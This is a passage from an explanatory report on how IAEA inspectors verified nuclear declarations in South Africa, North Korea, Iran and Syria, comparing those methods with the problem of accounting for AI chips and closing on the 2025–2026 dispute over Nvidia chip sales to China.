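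South Africa withheld one set of documents, the shipping papers for imported uranium that was outside safeguards, because it wanted to protect its suppliers. Some of this uranium was already slightly enriched. Figures in Thomas Cochran's study of the programme, discussed below, imply that enriching uranium to 3.25% takes about half as much effort per kilogram of uranium-235 as enriching it to 90%. An operator who secretly fed the plant with imported 3.25% uranium could therefore have made far more bomb material than the records suggested. The inspectors analysed samples for signs of this and found none.

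They also visited other sites and took environmental samples, with less success. At Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, they saw a corrugated-metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop. They found no evidence of a nuclear test there. But South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for an underground test. In 1987 it put a corrugated-iron shed over one of them, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation. Samples could not show what the shafts were for, because no nuclear device had exploded at the site.

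### The discrepancy in the waste

An enrichment plant's material accounts have to balance both for total uranium and for uranium-235 alone. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that its calculations for uranium-235 showed an "apparent discrepancy" at both plants. It suspected that poor measurement of the waste had caused the discrepancy.

Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed the pilot plant's balance from outside. Let *F* be the weight of natural uranium fed into the plant, *H* the weight of highly enriched uranium that came out, and *T* the weight of the depleted uranium left over, which engineers call tails. Let *x* be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Leaving aside the small amount of low-enriched fuel that the plant also made, the two balances are:

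*F* = *H* + *T*

*x*<sub>F</sub>*F* = *x*<sub>H</sub>*H* + *x*<sub>T</sub>*T*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the weight of uranium-235 that should be in the highly enriched product:

*x*<sub>H</sub>*H* = (*x*<sub>F</sub> − *x*<sub>T</sub>)*T* + *x*<sub>F</sub>*H*

The feed contained 0.711% uranium-235, and South Africa put the average for the tails at 0.456%, so each kilogram of tails had lost 2.55 grams of uranium-235. Cochran learned that the plant had produced 370,643 kg of tails. He excluded about 75,600 kg from periods when the plant was starting up or making reactor fuel, which left about 295,000 kg. Multiplying by 2.55 grams gives 752 kg, and the last term adds 6 kg. By this reckoning, the highly enriched uranium should have contained about 758 kg of uranium-235.

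Managers regarded the tails as nearly worthless and had not weighed or analysed them accurately. The uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years, and the cylinders had filled in layers that nobody mixed, so a sample from one layer could misrepresent the rest. South Africa gave the standard deviation of the average uranium-235 content as 0.071 percentage points. For 370,643 kg of tails, that amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235. The Atomic Energy Corporation published twice that figure, 526 kg (two standard deviations), which equals 21 significant quantities.

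The tails, or waste, held about 1,690 kg of uranium-235, more than twice as much as the highly enriched uranium used for bombs. A small percentage error in measuring the tails therefore caused a large error in the estimate of the highly enriched uranium. Operators had measured the highly enriched uranium carefully because it was valuable, but inspectors could check its total only by using the tails, which nobody had cared about.

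Neither the IAEA nor South Africa published the size of the discrepancy. The Atomic Energy Corporation said only that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was above 88 kg, since otherwise the corporation would presumably have said "six times", though he conceded that it might be smaller. He also inferred that the calculated production of highly enriched uranium was higher than the amount South Africa had declared. A discrepancy of 88 to 105 kg would be about four significant quantities.

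South Africa maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. The tails would account for it if they averaged about 0.48% uranium-235 instead of 0.456%, a difference well within the measurement error. But Cochran pointed out that more accurate measurements could just as easily have widened the gap. A discrepancy of that size was no evidence that South Africa had hidden anything, but the uncertainty was too large for the balance alone to rule it out.

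### What changed after the disclosure

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, later said that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than it needed to fuel its only research reactor that used it. Cochran's estimates support this. He estimated that the reactor used about 3.6 kg of uranium-235 a year at its usual power and that South Africa had about 660 kg, enough for more than 180 years.

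South Africa had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents the day before the announcement, but enough remained for inspectors to trace the bomb material. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes their audit of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. The audit showed that all the highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor had come back. Inspectors also compared identification numbers on surviving bomb components with the log books kept for each weapon. They could not audit transfers of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because South Africa considered both to be ordinary metal and had kept no records of those transfers.

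Meanwhile, the inspectors had returned to the pilot plant's uranium balance, making four more visits and re-examining particular periods of operation and shutdown. South Africa supplied technical reports on the plant's unusual chemical losses, which occurred because its gas mixture reacted with the materials it was built from. In August 1979 a runaway reaction between the two gases had stopped production, and Cochran did not know how much of the uranium inside the plant the operators had recovered. To help close the balance, inspectors also estimated how much uranium was in thousands of waste drums stored on a snake-infested hill. Perricos admitted that it had been hard to choose a properly random sample.

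By September 1993, the explanations had accounted for much of the discrepancy. The IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's output matched its input.

The inspectors also used many thousands of operating records to estimate the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. A material balance alone would not have revealed secret production if someone had brought in undeclared uranium and taken out the resulting product and waste, because the additions and removals would have cancelled out. But enriching the extra uranium would still have required machines and electricity. The plant's estimated capacity was consistent with the declared amount, so there was little room for a large secret output.

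This is good evidence, though outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The IAEA published no figure for the remaining discrepancy, and the exact stock of highly enriched uranium was still secret when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reported expert estimates of about 800 kg. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved when the IAEA gave its verdict on the smaller one. Inspectors had given that discrepancy lower priority because the larger plant made only low-enriched uranium.

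South Africa was also unusually cooperative, having invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". Even so, the check took 21 months by Stumpf's count, and by September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions to the country. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos stress in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) how much the work depended on access to closed plants and old operating records. The broader conclusion took far longer. South Africa adopted an Additional Protocol in 2002, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for 2010 or 2011, about two decades after the first declaration. The text and a footnote of the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) point to different years.

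### In what sense fissile material is rare

Uranium is not rare, although people often say that nuclear weapons are easier to control than other technologies because their ingredients are. South Africa had 19 uranium mines by 1955, and its gold mines also produced uranium. A plant near Johannesburg turned slurry from those gold mines into uranium oxide. South Africa did not have to include the plant or its uranium in its first declaration, because safeguards agreements do not require full reporting and inspection of uranium at such an early stage of processing.

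Enriched uranium and plutonium separated from reactor fuel are scarce. By Cochran's estimate, South Africa's pilot enrichment plant used about 350 kg of natural uranium for every kilogram of 90% enriched product. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium nearly seven years after construction began. Even then, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), it had technical problems and made less weapon-grade uranium than planned. The larger plant contained 56 modules with about 500,000 separating elements in each. To make plutonium, a country needs a reactor and then a separation plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

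These plants can often be identified from a distance. American intelligence noticed North Korea's reactor during its construction, and in 1989 the press reported a long, narrow building nearby that looked like a separation plant. But analysts had failed to recognise Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya before the Gulf War, and a small plant would be even harder to find. Cost can't be relied on to prevent a weapons programme either. Stumpf put the cost of South Africa's entire programme at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, and concluded that a reasonably industrialised country could manage it.

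Fissile material comes only from a few kinds of plant, all difficult to build and most hard to hide. Inspectors who know of every such plant can put a limit on how much material exists. In South Africa, one pilot plant had made all the country's own highly enriched uranium, so inspectors could check much of the declaration by reconstructing that plant's production. AI chips also come from a few specialised factories, so inspectors could in principle account for them in a similar way, but not for the calculations the chips perform, because no law of physics conserves a calculation.

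### How North Korea's plutonium revealed its age

North Korea's plutonium came from a small reactor at Yongbyon that had been running since 1986. Neutrons in a reactor turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, which North Korea extracted in a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials told the IAEA that they had extracted plutonium there in only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

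Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes at the end of the production line, where workers had handled newly purified plutonium, and took samples of the waste. North Korea had no obligation to allow the swipes. Inspectors told PNNL that the North Koreans agreed because they did not know how much a laboratory could learn from the swipes. The methods had only recently proved effective in Iraq.

A laboratory can learn when somebody purified the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains several isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Americium is a different element, so chemical purification removes it. New americium then builds up at a known rate.

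Suppose the purified plutonium contains *N* atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium. After *t* years, *N*e<sup>−0.0485*t*</sup> of those atoms are left, where 0.0485 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 14.3. The others have become americium-241, which has a half-life of more than 400 years, so almost none of it has decayed in turn. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 atoms to plutonium-241 atoms, then *R* = e<sup>0.0485*t*</sup> − 1. Solving for the age gives:

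*t* ≈ ln(1 + *R*) / 0.0485 years

If a swipe contains one atom of americium-241 for every ten of plutonium-241, *R* is 0.1. The logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953, and dividing that by 0.0485 gives an age of 1.97 years. A laboratory that found this ratio in mid-1992 would conclude that somebody had purified the plutonium in mid-1990. The age depends only on the ratio, so a speck gives the same result as an ingot. Measuring the ratio to within 1% dates the purification to within about a week, provided it removed all the americium.

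A single campaign in 1990 should have left plutonium of one age. In mid-1992, plutonium purified one, two and three years earlier would have had americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratios of about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16, which are easy to tell apart. Albright reports that the IAEA's analyses pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Leftover americium makes plutonium look older than it is, never younger. If workers had failed to remove all the americium in 1990, that might explain a date of 1989, but not one of 1991. Mixing plutonium of different ages can also produce a wrong date. For example, equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would together appear to date from 1990. But a mixture's apparent age always falls between the ages of its parts, so plutonium from one campaign could not have produced three dates.

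Another possible innocent explanation is that workers could have purified the same 100 grams again in 1991, since americium dates only the last purification. The dates contradicted North Korea's account of a single campaign, but they did not by themselves prove that it had processed more fuel. To show that, the inspectors needed to compare the plutonium with the waste.

### Product and waste that did not match

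The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change the proportions of the two isotopes. If the declared plutonium and the waste had come from the same rods, traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same proportions as the declared plutonium. Neither the traces in the waste nor those in the glove boxes matched it.

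The mismatch implied that North Korea had processed other fuel as well. The isotopes also indicated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, so each rod would have contained more plutonium.

To explain the inconsistencies, North Korea said that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from the fuel of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that the old waste had mixed with the new. It also said that the IAEA had failed to allow for uneven irradiation within the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might account for a few of the inconsistencies. It did not account for the measurements from the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records. Inspectors had used South Africa's thousands of records to gradually reduce a discrepancy, but they had little against which to test North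 Korea's account.

Inspectors could not tell from the isotopes how much plutonium was missing. A 1993 statement by the IAEA left open whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. It was probably a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel had come from the research reactor, but it might be several kilograms if the fuel had come from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Using information from intelligence agencies as well as inspectors, Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, or roughly one significant quantity. He warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated the danger.

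### When North Korea refused access

Inspectors needed to see the rest of the waste to settle the quantity. Satellite photographs supplied by the United States showed two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory where it might be. One had a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one in Iraq. Later pictures showed it covered with earth and landscaping. The other was a two-storey building. It appeared to have only one storey in later pictures because somebody had piled earth around the lower floor. Two trenches, apparently for pipes, had connected the building to the laboratory.

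Inspectors had been inside that building in September 1992, before they received the photographs. They saw a one-storey military building with no sign of a basement, and they had brought no equipment that could have detected one. When they asked to return and take samples from below ground, North Korea refused, saying both places were military sites unrelated to nuclear work.

In February 1993 the IAEA's governing board demanded a special inspection. Safeguards agreements already allowed such inspections, but the agency had been reluctant to use them because they implied suspicion. The board looked at the satellite pictures before deciding, although it had previously held that the IAEA should not use information that only some governments could provide. One inspector told PNNL that dropping this rule mattered more than the inspection request, because intelligence from member states then became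 a normal part of safeguards.

On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect, but still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

The reactor's fuel rods were another source of evidence. North Korea said that almost all of the original fuel from 1986 was still inside, in which case the rods should have shown the effects of eight years of irradiation. If workers had secretly replaced them, the newer rods would have shown less. Irradiation varies from one part of a reactor to another, so inspectors needed to know where each rod had been to interpret its measurements. In May 1994, North Korea began to unload the fuel and refused to let them choose rods from particular positions. It offered samples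 from the storage pond instead, but the inspectors declined because by then nobody could tell where in the reactor a given rod had been.

The fuel still existed, with its isotopes intact, but North Korea had made it useless for reconstructing the reactor's history. In January 2003 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

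## Iran and Syria: traces that survived cleaning and demolition, and what they could not show

North Korea had spoiled the evidence in its reactor fuel, but Iran and Syria tried to remove evidence altogether. Over two decades they renovated, scraped, paved or demolished places that inspectors wanted to examine, but inspectors still found particles of processed uranium at most of them. The inspectors had more trouble establishing how the particles had got there, how much uranium there had been and where the rest was.

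### A renovated workshop in Tehran

Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran made and tested parts for gas centrifuges. Early in 2003, IAEA inspectors asked to take swipe samples there. Iran refused until August, when the inspectors saw that workers had altered the building considerably. The swipes still picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran had maintained that it developed its centrifuges without putting any uranium through them, but in October it admitted having tested some at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002.

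But a few test machines could hardly have produced the highly enriched particles. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought through middlemen. The parts turned out to come from Pakistan, which later supplied centrifuge parts for comparison. In 2005 the IAEA found that the results, on balance, supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched uranium.

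Isotopes show what happened to the uranium in a particle, but not where it happened or how the particle reached the wall. Dust from a plant can cross a border inside a used machine, so anyone relying on the isotopes alone might have concluded that Iran had made bomb material in Tehran. Better laboratory instruments would not have solved this problem, because the analysts needed something from Pakistan to compare the particles with.

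### Four places that Iran had not declared

In September 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Satellite pictures showed items leaving the warehouse that July and August, and scraping and landscaping from early November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Samples that inspectors took in February 2019 contained multiple particles of natural uranium whose composition suggested conversion, the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment or use as fuel.

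Further analysis of the same samples found particles of slightly depleted uranium, and particles of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, a sign that the uranium had been in a reactor. Both kinds resembled particles that had previously reached Iran on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA made this comparison only for these particles, not for the natural uranium.

Some of the containers at Turquzabad had apparently come from Varamin, where the IAEA believes Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. The plant milled uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide, and may have made fluorides on a laboratory scale. Iran later demolished most of the buildings, scraped the ground and landscaped it. *Iran U.N. Inspectors Find Radioactive Traces, Raising Fresh Concerns* (Norman, 2021) reports that Iran denied inspectors access to Varamin and one other site for seven months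 in 2020. The samples inspectors took that autumn, about 17 years after the plant had stopped, still contained processed uranium and supported the IAEA's indications that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad.

The other site was Marivan, near Abadeh, where Iran had tested conventional explosives. The IAEA had information that Iran might have planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. In July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, satellite images began to show buildings being demolished at Marivan. Inspectors still found processed uranium there in 2020. After their visit, two bunkers at the site also disappeared.

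Iran said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, and that part of Marivan had supported a mine and had stood abandoned from 1994 to 2018. Satellite pictures were inconsistent with both accounts, and neither account explained the uranium. Iran then suggested that a third party might have contaminated the sites as sabotage.

Isotope analysis cannot rule this out, since a planted particle would look the same in a mass spectrometer as one that had leaked from a facility. But Iran offered no evidence of sabotage, and the IAEA's case also rested on the satellite pictures, photographs of the bunkers and information about what Iran had done at each place. Even so, in 2022 the agency could say only that Iran had not clarified where the particles came from.

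The demolition was suspicious in itself, particularly so soon after a laboratory result. But Iran said that a private buyer had knocked down the buildings at Marivan to recover the metal, and that looters had damaged the bunkers before the authorities demolished them.

### When too little is left

The fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, shows that cleaning can succeed. Iran had levelled and cleared it so extensively that the IAEA saw no value in visiting when it took up the case in 2019 and 2020. The agency relied on other information, including photographs, to conclude that in 2003 somebody there had drilled into at least one of ten discs of natural uranium metal and chemically processed the flakes. The ten discs weighed about 10 kg in total.

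Inspectors looked for the disc at a declared laboratory where Iran had made similar ones. They could not identify it, but they also could not rule out that someone had melted it and recast it into the laboratory's declared stock. Measuring that stock could not settle the question, because all natural uranium has nearly the same mix of isotopes and the disc's metal would look like the rest.

If inspectors had sampled Lavisan-Shian and found nothing, the result would have been weak evidence that uranium was never there, because the clearing had made them much less likely to find any traces. A government can therefore benefit from cleaning a site even if everyone sees it do so.

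Samples from Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, contained uranium particles, but the evidence was inconclusive. The IAEA had information that Iran had tested high explosives in a chamber there, and in 2012 it asked to visit. Iran refused, then covered the main building with a shroud, replaced or refurbished walls and part of a roof, demolished five nearby buildings, and paved and landscaped the surroundings. This account comes from *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. In 2015 Iranian staff took the samples themselves while the IAEA watched remotely.

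The samples contained two particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Iran said it had stored chemicals for explosives in the building, but the samples contained no explosives or ingredients for making them. The IAEA concluded that its information did not support Iran's account, but two particles were too few to connect the building definitively with nuclear work. FDD complained that the agency's later reports did not mention any request to take more samples, the usual next step after an inconclusive result.

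A simple model shows why the number of particles matters. Suppose stray contamination puts an average of half a particle into the samples from an innocent site, with each particle arriving independently. The chance of finding two or more is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>(1 + 0.5), or about 9%, while the chance of finding ten or more is less than one in a billion. But stray particles do not always arrive independently, because one dirty glove or second-hand machine can shed hundreds. A large number of particles is therefore good evidence only if inspectors can rule out a single contaminated object as the source, as they had tried to do with the parts from Pakistan.

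### A bombed reactor in Syria

In September 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA learned only in 2008 of the allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Some member states also told the agency about three other locations they believed were connected with the building. The IAEA (2008) reported that Syria agreed to a visit and sampling at the bombed site.

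The IAEA (2009) reported that the samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria played down the result in a reply that the IAEA (2008) reproduced, expressing surprise that some samples contained so few particles, given that Israel had destroyed the building with missiles of unknown composition. But weapons that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, and these particles had natural isotope proportions. Syria later argued that the particles could not have come from the building because it had still been under construction. It also said that it had disposed of the debris, according to a later IAEA report (2009).

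Inspectors also found unexpected uranium particles at a small, declared research reactor in Damascus. Syria first blamed reference materials used in experiments there. When the IAEA's analysis contradicted this, Syria suggested the particles came from uranium powder it had produced and small amounts of an undeclared, imported uranium compound, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Disputes Syrian Uranium Claims*. The IAEA looked for a link between these particles and those from Dair Alzour, according to Arab News' *Syrian nuclear activity at bombed site suspected*.

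The particles from the bombed site showed that processed uranium had been there, but not that the building was a reactor, since people also process natural uranium for other purposes. In June 2011 the IAEA's board nevertheless found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building an undeclared reactor. The IAEA (2024) recalled this finding because Syria had still not settled the matter. Nobody outside the Syrian government and its helpers knew how much fuel Syria had made for the reactor, or where it was. Hibbs (2013), a specialist in nuclear safeguards, wrote during the civil war that if Syria had hidden uranium, more and more people might know where it was.

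In 2024, about 17 years after the bombing, inspectors sampled the three related locations. At one of them they found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The IAEA reported the result in September 2025, after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad. The new government said it had no information that might explain the particles. According to The New Arab, the report reached no conclusion about what the particles meant.

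In a letter on 17 July 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material and invited inspectors to see it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building one and had made the fuel for it inside the country. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (EEAS, 2026) describes the reactor as similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon.

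Syria did have an undeclared stock of processed natural uranium, as the particles had suggested. But a thousand grains, each a micrometre across, together contain only about five billionths of a gram of uranium. They could not have shown whether Syria had 73 kilograms or 73 tonnes, or that the metal was in a store near Damascus, hundreds of kilometres away. Inspectors learned the amount and location only after a change of government. The board closed the case on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). In *Syria*, a statement to the board, Farrey (2026) said Britain still wanted to know where the material had originally come from.

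### Why inspectors need a tip

At nearly all of these places, inspectors had a reason for suspicion before they took swipe samples. Baker found the same pattern across four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies. Four cases are not many, but there is also a practical reason to expect the pattern.

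Searching a whole country with swipes would take far too many samples. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres. Even if every secret plant shed enough dust for inspectors to detect it from 5 km away in any direction, each sampling point would cover only about 79 square kilometres, and Iran would need at least 21,000 points. At one sample per point, a single survey would take as many samples as the IAEA would collect worldwide in about 45 years at its 2021 rate. The survey would also miss any plant built after inspectors had passed.

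Sampling can help with some weaknesses of tips. The governments that supply tips may have their own motives. In these cases, Israel made the public accusation about Turquzabad and had bombed the Syrian site. Traces in a sample let inspectors check part of an accusation without trusting the accuser. Tips can also be right about a place but imprecise about what is there. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), Israel and the United States had closely monitored a Syrian facility called Site 99 for two years. Israeli officials said that Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project there. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a US official said before the inspection that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The store that inspectors verified held uranium metal.

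Inspectors can do little with even a good tip unless they have access. Foreign governments watched Site 99 for two years, but the IAEA could weigh and seal uranium there only after Syria invited it in. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the new government had promised the agency unrestricted access in June 2025, more than a year before the disclosure. An inspectorate for AI chips would also depend on tips and access, and it would find accusations harder to test because it could not use swipe samples.

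### A few grains at 83.7%

Particles can also raise questions about a declared site that inspectors visit often. Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, was producing uranium enriched to 60%. In January 2023 inspectors discovered that Iran had changed how it connected two cascades, groups of centrifuges that pass gas from one machine to the next. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reported that the IAEA complained that Iran had made a "substantial change" without informing it in advance. Swipes from the plant then revealed particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% usual for weapons.

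Iran said that the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, which is physically possible. The enrichment at the top of a cascade depends partly on how fast operators feed gas in and draw the product off. If they draw it off more slowly for a while, the gas there can become more enriched than they planned. Any gas that leaks at that moment leaves particles enriched to the higher level, even if the product in the cylinders averages 60%. Particle analysis can therefore detect a brief accident as easily as a deliberate experiment.

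The particles proved that uranium at Fordow had reached 83.7%, but not whether Iran had intended it to. To determine that, inspectors needed to know how Iran had run the centrifuges and what it had collected from them. In May 2023 the IAEA reported that the information Iran had supplied was not inconsistent with its explanation that the enrichment was accidental, and that the agency had no further questions at that stage. This falls short of confirming Iran's explanation.

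### The uranium that inspectors lost track of

The uranium enriched to 60% became a much larger problem in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates the stock on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The last column below is each weight multiplied by the highest enrichment in its category, so it is an upper limit on the uranium-235 content.

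| Enrichment of the hexafluoride | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

Another 834.4 kg was in other chemical forms, which brings the total to 9,874.9 kg. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and the rest is an estimate. The 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, counting one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) per weapon.

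This most sensitive material takes up little room. As solid hexafluoride, it would weigh about 650 kg and fill about 130 litres (at roughly 5 grams per cubic centimetre), less than a household bathtub. Iran would have to divide it among many containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few vehicles could still carry it.

Before the attacks, inspectors had what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Seals, cameras and repeated visits gave them reason to believe that their earlier measurements of each container still held. The attacks and Iran's refusal of access ended that continuity. In its June report, the agency says that it cannot provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched stock. The 440.9 kg figure therefore applies to one day in 2025, and later reports repeat it because nobody has been able to measure the material since.

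The IAEA has some indications of where the material might be. Before the attacks, Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying. In March the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was still there.

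As of its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the agency also did not know exactly where one Iranian enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them.

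Environmental sampling would do little to fill these gaps. If inspectors swiped the tunnel walls and found uranium enriched to 60%, they would only confirm Iran's declaration that such material had been there. They would not learn how much remained or where the rest had gone. At the bombed plants, the explosions may have scattered uranium, so finding it outside a damaged hall would not prove that somebody had removed a container.

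To account for the stock, inspectors would have to find the containers, measure their contents and compare the total with the old figure. Even then, a shortfall could mean that Iran had hidden some of the uranium or that the bombs had buried or dispersed it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in November 2026 that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Within Iran, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the preceding quarter.

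## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China: is a chip dangerous in itself, as plutonium is?

The highly enriched uranium that inspectors lost track of in Iran is dangerous wherever it is. In 2025 and 2026, Americans argued over whether AI chips are also dangerous in themselves, because Nvidia wanted to sell two of its chips, the H20 and later the H200, to China. The answer affects what an inspector can conclude from finding a chip. Finding undeclared plutonium is enough to establish that there is a serious problem, but if a chip is dangerous only in some uses, the inspector still has to establish how its owner used it.

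### A chip that was legal in small groups

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia could still sell the H20 there in early 2025 because the limits were based on calculating speed, and the H20 is not especially fast at training models. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that the limits did not account for the chip's real strength, which is inference, or running a finished model. It said the H20 outperformed the H100, a chip Nvidia could not sell to China, by 20% at inference. Developers had also begun to use inference to build new models, for instance by having existing models write training data.

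ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP thought these sales were probably already illegal because of how the buyers were likely to arrange the chips. A separate rule banned exports of chips to China, even less advanced ones, for use in a supercomputer above a certain performance. IFP calculated that a data centre with fewer than about 2,700 H20s would stay under that limit. To use the whole order lawfully, the companies would have needed nearly 500 separate data centres, and they had strong reasons to build a few large ones instead.

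IFP also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule. Tencent's reports suggested that it might have trained a large model on H20s, and IFP calculated that training it on a lawful cluster would have taken at least four months. This is weak evidence, since Tencent had not disclosed the training time and four months is not implausible. IFP conceded that Chinese companies might, in theory, have built no restricted supercomputer.

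Soon after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. A customs officer could not have determined this by examining an H20, because the 2,700th chip in a data centre is identical to the first.

### Nuclear weapons, enriched uranium or electricity

By January 2026 the argument was about the H200, a much more powerful chip. President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell it to Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, objected in an interview at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He added that it was like boasting that Boeing had made the casings, according to the fuller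 quotation in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

In April, in the interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a milder comparison, likening computing power to enriched uranium, an ingredient with good and bad uses. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called this "a lousy analogy" and later said, "We're not enriched uranium. It's a chip." He added that China could make such chips itself, and that if they were older and slower, it could connect more of them because it had electricity to spare.

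Patel replied that Chinese developers complained of a shortage of computing power, and that some estimates put China's supply at a tenth of America's. He worried about AI models that can find unknown flaws in software. He argued that more chips would help China train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. He said a chip was not a nuclear weapon, but "it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory and even electricity.

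Both executives had a commercial interest. Huang's company sold the chips, and Amodei's competes with Chinese developers, although Nvidia had announced plans to invest in Anthropic.

Huang's point that China can make its own chips bears on whether an export ban would work, but it does not show that the chips are harmless. China can also enrich its own uranium, and that does not make the uranium any safer. His remark about electricity is a better objection, because a dangerous project may depend on many things that nobody would treat as weapons. Patel said that the United States would not want to send enriched uranium to other countries, but countries do trade low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel, under safeguards, so governments distinguish between grades, recipients and purposes even with uranium.

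### The export rules at the end of 2026

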